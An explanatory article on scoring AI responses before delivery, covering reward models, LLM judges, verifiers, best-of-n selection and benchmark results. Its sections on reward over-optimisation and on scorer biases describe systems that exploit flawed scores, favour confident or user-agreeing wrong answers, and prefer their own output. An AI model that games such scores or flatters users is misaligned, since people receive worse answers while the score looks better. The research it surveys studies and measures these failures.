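# Automatic quality scoring of AI responses before delivery, and what goes wrong when the score is optimised

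## What it means to score a response before delivering it

In automatic quality scoring before delivery, a program rates an AI system's response before the user sees it, and the rating determines what the user gets. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes its text piece by piece and picks each piece partly at random, so asking it the same question five times will usually produce five different responses, some better than others. An operator can show the user the first response. Or the system can write several, rate them all and deliver the one with the best rating, or deliver nothing if none rates well enough. Scoring is simple to set up and often helps a good deal. But the rating is only an estimate of quality, and a system that relies on it too heavily can deliver worse responses than one that relies on it lightly.

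### One request through the pipeline

In an invented example, a customer asks the assistant on a bank's website what it costs to send money abroad. The model that writes the responses, the *generator*, produces four *candidates*, or responses that have not yet been delivered. The first gives the correct fee of 2%. The second says that transfers are free, which is true only within the country. The third gives the correct fee but adds an exchange-rate guarantee that the bank does not offer. The fourth is long and polite but doesn't state the fee. A separate program, the *scorer*, takes in the question, the bank's list of fees and each candidate, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The correct answer gets 0.91, the one with the invented guarantee 0.62, and the other two less than 0.5. The system delivers the correct answer.

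Suppose the generator had never produced the correct answer, so that the best score was 0.62. If the bank has set a *rejection threshold* of 0.7, meaning that the system sends no candidate with a lower score, the customer will not see the invented guarantee. The system can instead generate more candidates, pass the customer to an employee, or reply that it cannot answer. The best option depends on how much a delay, extra staff work or a wrong answer would harm the bank.

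The scorer in this story could be almost anything that rates responses, from a set of software tests to a second language model instructed to grade them. The system used its scores both to choose among candidates and to reject bad ones, and a scorer can be good at the first but poor at the second. Choosing requires only that the scores rank the candidates for this one question correctly, and it always delivers something, even if all four candidates are bad. Rejecting compares a score with a fixed threshold, so it works even with a single candidate, but each score must correspond to a particular level of quality. A 0.7 on a question about fees should indicate roughly the same quality as a 0.7 on a question about mortgages. Adding 0.2 to every score would not change which candidate is chosen, but the candidate with the invented guarantee would now pass the threshold.

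Many systems also run filters for harmful content, which are easy to confuse with quality filters because both rate a response and block it if the rating falls on the wrong side of a threshold. A quality filter measures how good a response is, while a harm filter checks whether anyone should receive it at all. Accurate, well-written instructions for making a nerve agent would score highly for quality but should still be blocked. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 with separate classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that look for dangerous material in both the user's input and the model's output, especially material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers don't check whether a harmless response is correct, and Anthropic acknowledges that they sometimes flag harmless text.

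### The score and what it stands for

*True quality* is whatever the score is meant to measure. For the bank, it is whether customers get correct and useful answers. For software, it may be whether the program works, and for advice, it may be the recipients' considered judgement. The scorer returns a *quality score*, which is an estimate of true quality. Research papers often call this score a proxy or a proxy reward.

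The score is an estimate because establishing a response's true quality takes too much work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives the examples of judging how helpful a response is or how factually accurate a claim is. A person would have to check carefully, and no one can do that for every candidate response while a user waits. OpenAI therefore trains a model to predict which responses people would prefer, and uses the predictions instead. The company also concedes that human preferences can miss what people really care about, so the score may be an estimate of something that only approximates quality.

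The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, when writing about monetary policy. He observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them as instruments of control. For example, some measure of the money supply may move with inflation, but when a central bank uses that measure to set policy, banks and borrowers change their behaviour and the relationship weakens. People now quote a shorter and more general version as *Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

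In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers whether chatbot responses made sense in context. As a check, they built GenericBot, a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". The workers labelled 70% of its responses sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot of the time that was plainly better at conversation. Making sense is a reasonable thing to measure, and it probably tracks quality among ordinary chatbots, but it stops doing so when a chatbot is built to do well on that measure and nothing else. The researchers added a second question, whether the response was specific to the conversation, and DialoGPT then led GenericBot by 51% to 35% on the average of the two measures.

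GenericBot's designers set out to expose the measure's flaws, but a system that picks the highest-scoring candidate can exploit a scorer's flaws unintentionally, because responses that exploit them are among those that score highest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the term *over-optimisation* for optimising against a learned scorer so far that it harms the true objective. In practice, the quality score keeps rising while true quality falls. This is worse than a score that overstates an improvement. If the score rises a lot and users get a slightly better response, the selection was still worth doing, whereas with over-optimisation, less selection would have given them a better response.

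### How far selection moves the output

Judging whether selection has gone too far requires a measure of how far it has gone. The usual one is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the responses a system delivers with those the generator would have produced without selection. It is measured in nats and is zero when selection has changed nothing.

Suppose a quarter of a generator's responses to a question cite a source, and the system discards candidates until one does. Each response that cites a source is then four times as likely to be delivered as it would be without selection. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of that factor over all delivered responses. Here the factor is always 4, so selection has moved the output by ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If only one response in a thousand had cited a source, the same procedure would have moved the output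 by about 6.9 nats. The divergence grows by one nat each time the share of responses kept becomes about 2.7 times smaller.

This measures *selection pressure*, meaning how far selection shifts what the system delivers, but not whether the shift is an improvement. If the system had kept the quarter of responses that happen to begin with a vowel, the result would still be 1.39 nats. Gao and colleagues make the same point about optimisation in general: some changes to a model's behaviour increase KL divergence without improving either the quality score or true quality, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL divergence. They conclude that the measure works well for tracking one method as it optimises harder, but poorly for comparing different methods.

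### From translation to chatbots

Machine translation researchers used scores to choose and reject outputs well before anyone did this with chatbots. Statistical translation systems of the early 2000s could list many possible translations of a sentence. Researchers found that a second model, using information that would have required too much computation in the first, could often move a better translation to the top of the list, which they called reranking. Around the same time, others began to predict how good a machine translation was without a human translation to compare it with, which is known as quality estimation. A translation agency could use these predictions to decide which sentences needed a human editor.

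Chatbot researchers took up reranking partly because neural models kept giving vague, all-purpose replies. Meena, the Google chatbot that Adiwardana and colleagues presented in 2020, addressed this with a method they called sample-and-rank. The generator sampled 20 candidate replies at random, and the system delivered the one to which the generator had assigned the highest probability, without using a separate scorer. Using 20 candidates instead of one raised the average of the sensibleness and specificity ratings by about 10 percentage points, but sensibleness was worse with 400 candidates than with 20.

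The paper does not explain that drop, but another of its comparisons points to a possible reason. For the question "Why do you like the ocean?" the researchers also tried beam search, which searches systematically for the most probable response instead of picking the best of a few random ones. Its responses had far higher probability scores than any random candidate, but they were things like "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Probability under the model was a useful guide when choosing among 20 ordinary candidates, but a poor one when the scores were extremely high. Choosing from 400 candidates probably moved Meena some way towards that extreme.

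Meena also had a crude quality filter. In about a third of test conversations with the basic version, the chatbot repeated itself towards the end, so the researchers added a rule that removed any candidate sharing a long run of text with an earlier turn. The rule raised the average rating from 74% to 79%, compared with 86% for human conversation. A separate classifier removed potentially sensitive or toxic candidates.

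Two years later Google's LaMDA put harm and quality into one explicit procedure. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, had crowd workers label thousands of conversations, and then trained the model to predict those labels for its own candidates. The same model therefore served as generator and scorer, and since it had already processed the conversation in order to write a response, scoring that response took only a few more pieces of text. The system first removed every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by

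3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is the predicted probability that human raters would apply that label, and delivered the top one. A bland candidate with probabilities of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.1 would score 3.15. A livelier one with 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 would score 3.7 and win, despite being somewhat more likely to make no sense. The triple weight on sensibleness had no deeper justification than that it worked well across the measures. Safety does not appear in the formula, so no amount of wit could buy back a candidate that had failed the safety threshold. That is a real design decision, since a single weighted sum of all four would have allowed exactly such a trade.

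OpenAI meanwhile moved from separate labels to direct comparisons. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained a scorer on people's choices between pairs of summaries, so they did not have to define what makes a summary good. Such a scorer is called a *reward model*, and using it to pick the highest-scoring of n candidates for delivery is now known as *best-of-n*. WebGPT, a 2021 system that answered questions by browsing the web, also used this method. OpenAI reports that picking the best of four WebGPT answers significantly increased human preference for the results, and that the best of 64 beat a version trained further by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its responses receive. OpenAI cautions that making 64 attempts also let the system visit many more websites.

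### Present use

The clearest recent figures come from software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. Each requires a patch, or change to existing code, which is then checked by hidden tests. For its "high compute" results, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make several attempts in parallel, threw out patches that broke the tests already visible in the project, and used an internal scoring model to pick the best remaining patch. This raised the share of problems solved from 77.2% to 82.0%. In May 2025 Anthropic had used the same procedure with two earlier models, and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 72.7% to 80.2%, a higher score than its successor, Sonnet 4.5, achieved without selection. The comparison is informative because the hidden tests, which stand for true quality, played no part in choosing the patch.

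These are benchmark results, and a scoring model is only one way to choose a response. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes an earlier Anthropic post that lists others, including picking the most common answer and having a second copy of the model check the work.

Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, can respond in several ways when a candidate solution is not good enough. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes a generator that proposes a solution and a verifier that checks it for flaws in ordinary language. A correct solution is delivered. One that needs minor fixes goes to a reviser and is then checked again, while a critically flawed one sends the process back to the generator. The agent can also report that it has failed to solve the problem. Luong and Mirrokni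 call this a key feature that made researchers' work more efficient, which is plausible because a wrong proof can take an expert a long time to refute.

Companies can also buy the rejection step on its own. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* documents a service from Amazon's cloud division for applications that answer from a given source text. The service scores each response on grounding, which is whether the source supports it, and on relevance, which is whether it addresses the question. Suppose the source gives the capitals of the United Kingdom and Japan, and the user asks for Japan's. "The capital of Japan is London" fails on grounding. The source does support "The capital of UK is London", but that response fails on relevance because the user asked about Japan. The customer sets a threshold from 0 to 0.99 for each score. If both are set to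 0.7, the service blocks any response that scores lower on either and shows the user a prepared message instead. Filters for harmful content are separate settings.

According to AWS's documentation, both the timing of the check and the score itself depend on how the service is used. When an application streams its text to the user as the model writes it, an irrelevant response can reach the user in full before the service marks it as irrelevant, so the check no longer comes before delivery. The service also has two tiers that evaluate responses differently. The older tier lowers the grounding score for any information the source does not state, including reasonable inferences, while the newer one accommodates reasoning and conversational phrasing. The same response can therefore get different scores in the two tiers, and AWS tells customers who switch to test their thresholds again on their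 own data.

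## How automatic scorers arrive at a score

Automatic scorers, like the two AWS tiers, compute their scores in different ways. A score of 0.8 may be a prediction of how human raters would judge the response, a grade given by a language model, or the share of the generator's attempts that ended in the same answer. These methods differ in cost and in how they fail.

### Reward models

A reward model takes a question and one response and returns a single number, the score. Developers usually start from an existing language model and replace its last step, which would pick the next piece of text, with one that outputs a score. The training data are preference pairs, each with a question, the response someone chose and the one they rejected. The people (or, increasingly, language models) who choose never give scores, so training has to find scores that would explain their choices.

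Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard formula for this, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of the two responses. Suppose a reward model gives 2.1 to the correct answer about the bank's transfer fee and 0.6 to the one with the invented guarantee. The difference is 1.5 and exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, so the formula gives a probability of 1/1.22, or 82%, that a person would choose the correct answer. Equal scores give 50%. During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.20 if the rater chose the correct answer and 1.70 if the rater chose the other one. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average penalty over all pairs.

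The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102.1 and 100.6 would predict the same 82% and fit the data equally well, so a score of 0 does not mean that a response is worthless. Each pair also compares responses to the same question, so a model could add 5 to the score of every response about mortgages and nothing to those about fees without changing any prediction checked in training. Scores for different questions may still be roughly comparable, since one model produces them all, but the formula does not require it. Reward models are therefore better suited to choosing among candidates for one question than to enforcing a fixed rejection threshold.

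The size of the gap between two scores shows how consistently people would choose the higher-scoring response, not how much better it is. A misspelt name that every rater notices and dislikes may produce a large gap, while a dangerous error that most raters miss may produce almost none.

Reward models take little compute to run because they process the text once without generating any, and they can be small. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the one with 1.7 billion beat a model with 70 billion on five of seven benchmarks. Most of the resources go into the preference data. The training set for these models has 26 million pairs. In a trial on part of the data, having language models check the pairs raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3.

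### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions for assessing a response. It needs no special training, and an operator can change the standard by editing the instructions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three ways of using one. The judge can rate a single response on a scale, say from 1 to 10. It can compare two responses and name the better one. Or it can follow a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria. The score is then the share of criteria that the response meets, or a weighted sum of them. A rubric for the bank might ask whether the response gives the 2% fee and whether it promises anything that is not in the fee list. HealthBench, a test for medical chatbots, has 48,562 such criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten each.

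The choice affects the cost. For 16 candidates, rating takes 16 calls to the judge, and checking ten criteria one at a time takes 160. Comparing every pair takes 120 calls, or 240 if the judge processes each pair in both orders. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices of $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens (pieces of text). At those prices, a call with 1,500 input tokens costs about 0.02 to 0.75 cents, which adds up for a service that handles millions of requests.

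Operators have judges compare each pair of responses in both orders because some judges favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second. Norman and colleagues measured this bias in a test of 21 judges that involved about 541,000 judgments. When every pair is shown in both orders, an unbiased judge should choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that, but Qwen 3 8B chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Running Qwen 3 8B again on the same pairs gave nearly the same verdicts, so getting the same result twice is no evidence that the result is right.

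Norman and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with known labels. JudgeBench has 350 items on which one response is objectively correct, and the judges' accuracy there ranged from 65% to 96%, against 50% for guessing. On MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences, all 21 judges scored between 79% and 85%. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench after a correction for chance agreement. An operator who needs correct answers therefore learns little from a judge's agreement with people's preferences. The researchers switched off the step-by-step reasoning that several newer models can do before answering, so those judges may be more accurate in ordinary use.

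Ratings of single responses can also change when a judge repeats them. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate the responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each, with the usual randomness in the judges' output. The most consistent judges gave their most common rating for that response only 70–80% of the time, and others did so 40–50% of the time. The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. Two judges gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to responses that had lost a preference comparison. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B rated the preferred response higher in half of the pairs and gave both responses the same rating in more than 40%, which leaves a system no basis for choosing between them.

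Turning off the randomness makes the judge write its most likely rating nearly every time, but this only hides the variation. Girrbach and colleagues instead use the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible rating and take their weighted average:

score = Σ i × P(rating i)

A judge's score can be the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If it gives 10% to a rating of 7, 60% to 8 and 30% to 9, the score is 8.2. With the 10% and 30% swapped, the score is 7.8, although 8 is still the most likely rating. Scores taken from a judge's probabilities improved average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points. Norman and colleagues report that most of the providers in their test do not release these probabilities, so many operators cannot use this method.

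### Verifiers

A verifier runs a fixed check and accepts or rejects the candidate. For software, the check is usually a set of unit tests, each of which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. Pombal and colleagues used 177 problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 5,685 tests in total, or about 32 per problem. Running such tests usually takes little computation, but someone has to write them and work out the correct outputs, and a program can pass them all and still fail on an untested input. Other verifiers check whether a response follows simple instructions about form, such as using no commas.

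Proof checkers come much closer to certainty. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof would be too long in print for anyone to check, so Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. Lean's small core program, the kernel, confirms that every step follows from the axioms. The next day the non-profit organisation that develops Lean reported that it had run the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

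For this to be a false accept, the kernel would need a bug that the proof happened to trigger. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them, so a false accept is close to impossible. But the kernel confirms only that the code proves the statement in the code. If someone had written one of the definitions in that statement wrongly, the kernel would have accepted a valid proof of a different theorem. People still have to read the statement and its definitions to check that they match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. This is feasible because the statement and definitions make up a tiny part of the 17 million lines.

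Most of the work in using a proof checker is writing the candidate response in a form the checker accepts. Many responses can't be written in such a form. For example, no proof checker can confirm that a letter of condolence is tactful.

### The generator's own confidence and agreement

A system can also use the generator's own probabilities as scores, as Meena did. The generator calculates a probability for each piece of text as it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response, so scoring takes almost no extra computation. Longer responses get lower scores because more numbers below 1 are multiplied together, so developers often average over the length. With or without averaging, the score measures how typical the response is of that generator, and a common misconception can easily score higher than the truth.

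One can also show the generator its own response, ask whether it is good, and use the probability it gives to "yes" as the score. Girrbach and colleagues tested this kind of score with several models as judges. It did at least as well as ordinary ratings at picking the better of two responses, but it matched people's graded ratings poorly because most probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

Scoring by agreement requires several responses to the same question. If 13 of 20 attempts at a maths problem end in 42, that answer scores 0.65, and the system delivers it because it is the most common. Twenty attempts take about twenty times as much compute as one, though a system that already produces many candidates needs no extra attempts. The method needs short answers that a program can compare. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) left it out of a comparison of scorers on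 research-level mathematics because the validity of such a solution often depends on more than a single final answer. Agreement also cannot expose a mistake that the generator makes every time.

### What scores respond to besides quality

Reward models and LLM judges learn from text in which good responses tend to share certain surface features, and their scores often respond to those features even when the quality is missing. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that gave 4.48 to a correct sentence explaining Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding an empty phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66. That is 0.18 above the correct sentence, which under the Bradley–Terry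 formula means only a 54% chance of being preferred. But a system that delivers the highest-scoring candidate would choose the longer wrong answer over the correct one every time.

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models for this weakness. Each question had one correct and one wrong response, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The best model overall picked the correct response 89% of the time when that response had the more elaborate style, but only 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing, when the wrong response did. An 8-billion-parameter *Skywork-Reward-V2* model has since scored 86.5% in the harder condition, and an experimental version of it reached 93.5%.

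That progress may partly reflect an opposite bias, against long responses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models, including that 8-billion-parameter one. For school maths problems, they paired a wrong solution with a correct one of similar length, and then with a padded version of the correct one that was more than twice as long. A scorer that judged only correctness would pick the correct solution equally often in both cases. The oldest model favoured the padded version, but several of the newer ones penalised it, so short wrong solutions sometimes scored higher than long correct ones. Fein and colleagues trace this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

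Studies disagree on whether LLM judges favour longer responses. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the verdicts of their 21 judges and the difference in length between the two responses, with every value below 0.011. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which checked which response was longer for each verdict, found that most of its judges favoured longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that part of the link between length and reward reflects real information, because longer responses often contain more. Even a judge that responded only to quality should then favour them somewhat, which makes the near-zero correlations a little puzzling. Norman and colleagues caution that they used a single set of instructions, and operators would be wise to measure the effect for their own judge.

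Scores also depend on how confident an answer sounds. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one, although users would be better off with the hedge. Selecting answers by such scores will tend to remove expressions of doubt, including justified ones.

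Agreement with the user has a similar effect. Fein and colleagues took only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. Depending on the model, the user's wrong answer then scored highest in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers could reduce the effects of length and hedging by finding a pattern in the model's internal calculations associated with each and subtracting it. This did not work well for agreement with the user, because it also lowered the scores of answers that agreed with users who were right.

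LLM judges have the same weakness. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested nine of them with misleading cues, such as a user's stated preference, an appeal to authority or a claim about what most people think. On factual questions, accuracy ranged from 50.5% to 97% depending on the judge and the cue, and no judge reached 91% on every cue. On matters of taste, when the user stated a preference, no judge averaged more than 60%. Each combination of judge, cue and question set had only 50 samples, so small differences between judges mean little.

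Some judges also favour responses they wrote themselves. Pombal and colleagues measured this with criteria that a program can check, so they knew the correct verdicts. They counted how often each judge marked failed criteria as met. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 did this 20 times as often for its own programs as for those of unrelated models. The ratio compares rare errors, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. For most of the other judges, the ratio was between 1 and 2. On HealthBench, where many criteria are matters of opinion, GPT-5 rated its own responses about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did, while two Llama judges were stricter with their own responses than with others. Taking a majority vote among judges from different companies reduced the bias but did not remove it.

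This matters when the same model writes and scores the responses, as in Google's LaMDA. A judge that marks failed criteria as met raises the scores of bad candidates more than those of good ones, because bad candidates fail more criteria. This brings the scores closer together.

Apart from these unintended weaknesses, people can also deliberately fool scorers into giving bad responses high scores.

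### Testing reward models

Researchers compare reward models by giving them responses of known quality and counting how often the best one gets the highest score. *RewardBench* (2024) did this with pairs of responses to questions about chat, reasoning and safety. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse results when developers used the reward models to train other models. Benchmarks for reward models can therefore suffer from Goodhart's law too.

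RewardBench 2, its successor, uses 1,865 prompts, most of them new ones from real users. Each usually comes with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety and keeping to the topic. A sixth category has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer to these questions above every wrong one, and give right answers such as "red" and "green" similar scores. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. The best result that Malik and colleagues list is 84.1%, again from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. That model scored 98.4% on keeping to the topic but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

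Malik and colleagues tested whether such results predict anything useful. They had one generator write 16 candidates for each question in seven other benchmarks, then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best candidate. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked. The benchmark is therefore a good guide for choosing a scorer, at least for 16 candidates from a generator of that type. It was a much weaker guide to how well the reward models worked in training.

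Scorers that do well on ordinary questions may not do well on very hard ones. Son and colleagues collected research-level maths problems, each with four correct and five wrong solutions by leading AI models, and calculated how often scorers ranked a correct solution above a wrong one. LLM judges did so 66–71% of the time. The researchers' own method, which tests whether a candidate solution helps a model solve related problems with known answers, reached 71–80%. But two reward models built for maths reached only 34% and 21%. A scorer that could not follow the mathematics would get about 50%, so a result of 21% means that the score was tracking something that the wrong solutions had more of.

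## Delivering the highest-scoring candidate

A scorer that usually ranks wrong solutions above correct ones, as those two maths reward models did, makes responses worse when a system uses it to choose between them. Most scorers do better than chance, though, and the simplest way to benefit from one is best-of-n, in which the generator writes n candidates independently and the system delivers the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. This doesn't require retraining the generator, and an operator can use a larger n for hard requests than for easy ones. It takes n times the computing for one response, plus n scorings, but the generator can write the candidates in parallel, so the user need not wait n times as long.

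### How strongly best-of-n selects

Imagine every response the generator might write to one prompt, lined up from the lowest score to the highest. For any one of them, let u be the probability that a random response scores lower, so that u = 0.5 marks the median. A response wins if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1), and it has n chances of being among the candidates. Selection therefore makes it

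n × u^(n−1)

times as likely to reach the user. With four candidates, the response at the very top becomes 4 times as likely, the median response half as likely, and one at u = 0.25 only a sixteenth as likely.

Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the delivered responses gives the KL divergence:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If every winner came from the very top of the score distribution, the result would be ln n. The subtracted term, which approaches 1 as n grows, accounts for winners from lower in the distribution.

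| Candidates (n) | KL divergence in nats | Chance that the winner outscores one fresh response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

Best-of-4 applies less than half the optimisation pressure of delivering only responses that score in the top quarter, which would apply 1.39 nats. The pressure also grows slowly, since at large n each doubling of the number of candidates adds only about 0.69 nats. OpenAI considers this slow growth the method's main limitation and uses reinforcement learning when it wants to optimise harder. It says best-of-n would need 60,000 candidates to match the roughly 10 nats that reinforcement learning reached on tasks such as summarisation.

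The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). Researchers had commonly treated it as exact. The bound can be far too high when the generator has few distinct responses. In their example, a generator produces one good response and one bad response equally often. Best-of-n delivers the good one with probability 1 − 1/2^n, so selection can at most double its frequency, and the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats for n = 64 and keeps rising with n.

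Tied scores have the same effect. A verifier that accepts a quarter of all candidates does not rank those that pass, so it can apply at most 1.39 nats, however many candidates are generated. The formula is very accurate for long responses and finely graded scores. Beirami and colleagues' bound puts the error for best-of-16 below 0.0005 nats if no single response has a probability above one in a million.

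### What winning means

The last column of the table follows from a symmetry. Adding one fresh response from the same generator to the n candidates gives n + 1 responses, each equally likely to have the highest score. The fresh response scores highest with probability 1/(n + 1), so the winner of the original n outscores it with probability n/(n + 1). If each tie counts as half a win, ties can only lower this figure. In the example with one good and one bad response, the winner is almost certainly good when n is large, but the fresh response is also good half of the time and ties with it, so the winning rate cannot exceed 75%.

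This argument holds even if the scorer is no good. If it assigned random numbers, the best of 64 responses would still outscore a fresh response 98.5% of the time. When an operator reports that selected responses beat unselected ones by the scorer's own ranking, the win rate depends only on n, the number of candidates.

In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), human raters compared best-of-64 answers with unselected answers from the same model and preferred the selected ones 68% of the time. If they had always agreed with the reward model, the figure would have been about 98.5%. Errors by the reward model explain some of the gap. But any two raters gave the same verdict only about 73% of the time, so even a perfect scorer would have fallen well short of 98.5%.

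### Testing every n with one pool of candidates

To choose a good value of n, an operator needs to know how true quality changes as n increases. Nakano and colleagues describe a method that produces one pool of N candidates per question and works out what would have happened with every smaller n. Running best-of-4, best-of-8, best-of-16 and so on separately, many times each, and checking only the winners would waste most of the candidates.

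The operator scores the whole pool and obtains a trusted measure of each candidate's true quality. Then the candidates are put in order of score, from rank 1 (lowest) to rank N (highest). Now consider every possible group of n candidates from the pool. The candidate at rank i wins a group if it belongs to it and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 candidates below it. Its share of wins is therefore

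C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying each candidate's true quality by its share of wins and adding up the results gives the estimate for best-of-n.

Suppose the bank's four candidates, from lowest score to highest, have a true quality of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. A response chosen at random has an expected quality of 0.4. The pool contains six pairs, and the candidates have the higher score in none, one, two and three of them respectively, so best-of-2 has an expected quality of (0.2 + 0.8 + 3.0)/6, or 0.67. The same calculation gives 0.85 for best-of-3 and 1.0 for best-of-4. In practice the operator averages over many questions and makes the pool larger than the largest n of interest, because when n equals the pool size N, the estimate for each question depends on the quality of a single candidate.

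The method's accuracy depends on how well it measures true quality. Nakano and colleagues replaced human raters with a second reward model, trained on separate data. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64, but the researchers expected them to be too high for large enough n, because the second model was also an imperfect scorer.

### Gains in answering questions and writing code

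WebGPT's 68% compares with 58% for a version that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, where 50% would mean no improvement. The best-of-64 answers also beat those written by the project's human demonstrators 56% of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with selection gained little over selection alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that one reason is that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, and selection depends on variety. They also found that, for a fixed computing budget, it is usually best to use some of it, but not too much, to generate extra candidates. The efficient combinations were 4 candidates from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion, and 64 from one with 175 billion.

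More recent results come mostly from coding agents, which work through a programming task over many steps, reading files, editing them and running commands. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) reports results for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. A single attempt solved 60.6% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Making five attempts and having a trained scorer pick one raised this to 66.4%, a gain of 29 problems. Anthropic gained about as much by selecting among patches from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

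The OpenHands team trained its scorer, called a critic, on past attempts. Each attempt scored 1 if its finished code passed every unit test and 0 otherwise. The team then gave each earlier step a value by multiplying that score by 0.99 for every step back from the end, so an action 50 steps before a successful finish counts as 0.61. This lets the critic estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends. Wang reports that the critic worked better than asking an existing model to rank the attempts, and hopes it will generalise better to everyday programming, which the benchmark does not test.

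Complete attempts by such agents are hard to compare because each leaves a long record full of repeated output and dead ends. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the model summarise each of 16 attempts and hold a knockout tournament between the summaries. The model votes eight times in each match between two summaries, and the one with more votes advances. Finding a winner takes 15 matches, or 120 votes. Summaries worked better than full records, and comparing two at a time worked better than comparing four, eight or all 16 at once.

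In the second round of their full method, the model makes 16 new attempts with the four best summaries from the first tournament as background, and another tournament picks the final one. With this method, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 70.9% to 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified and from 46.9% to 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 4.3 and 12.3 points. These gains are not due to selection alone, because the second set of attempts could learn from the first. The method solved some tasks that all 16 original attempts had failed, which no scorer could have done by choosing among those attempts. It also uses 32 attempts, plus the summaries and votes, so it takes more than 32 times as much compute as a single attempt.

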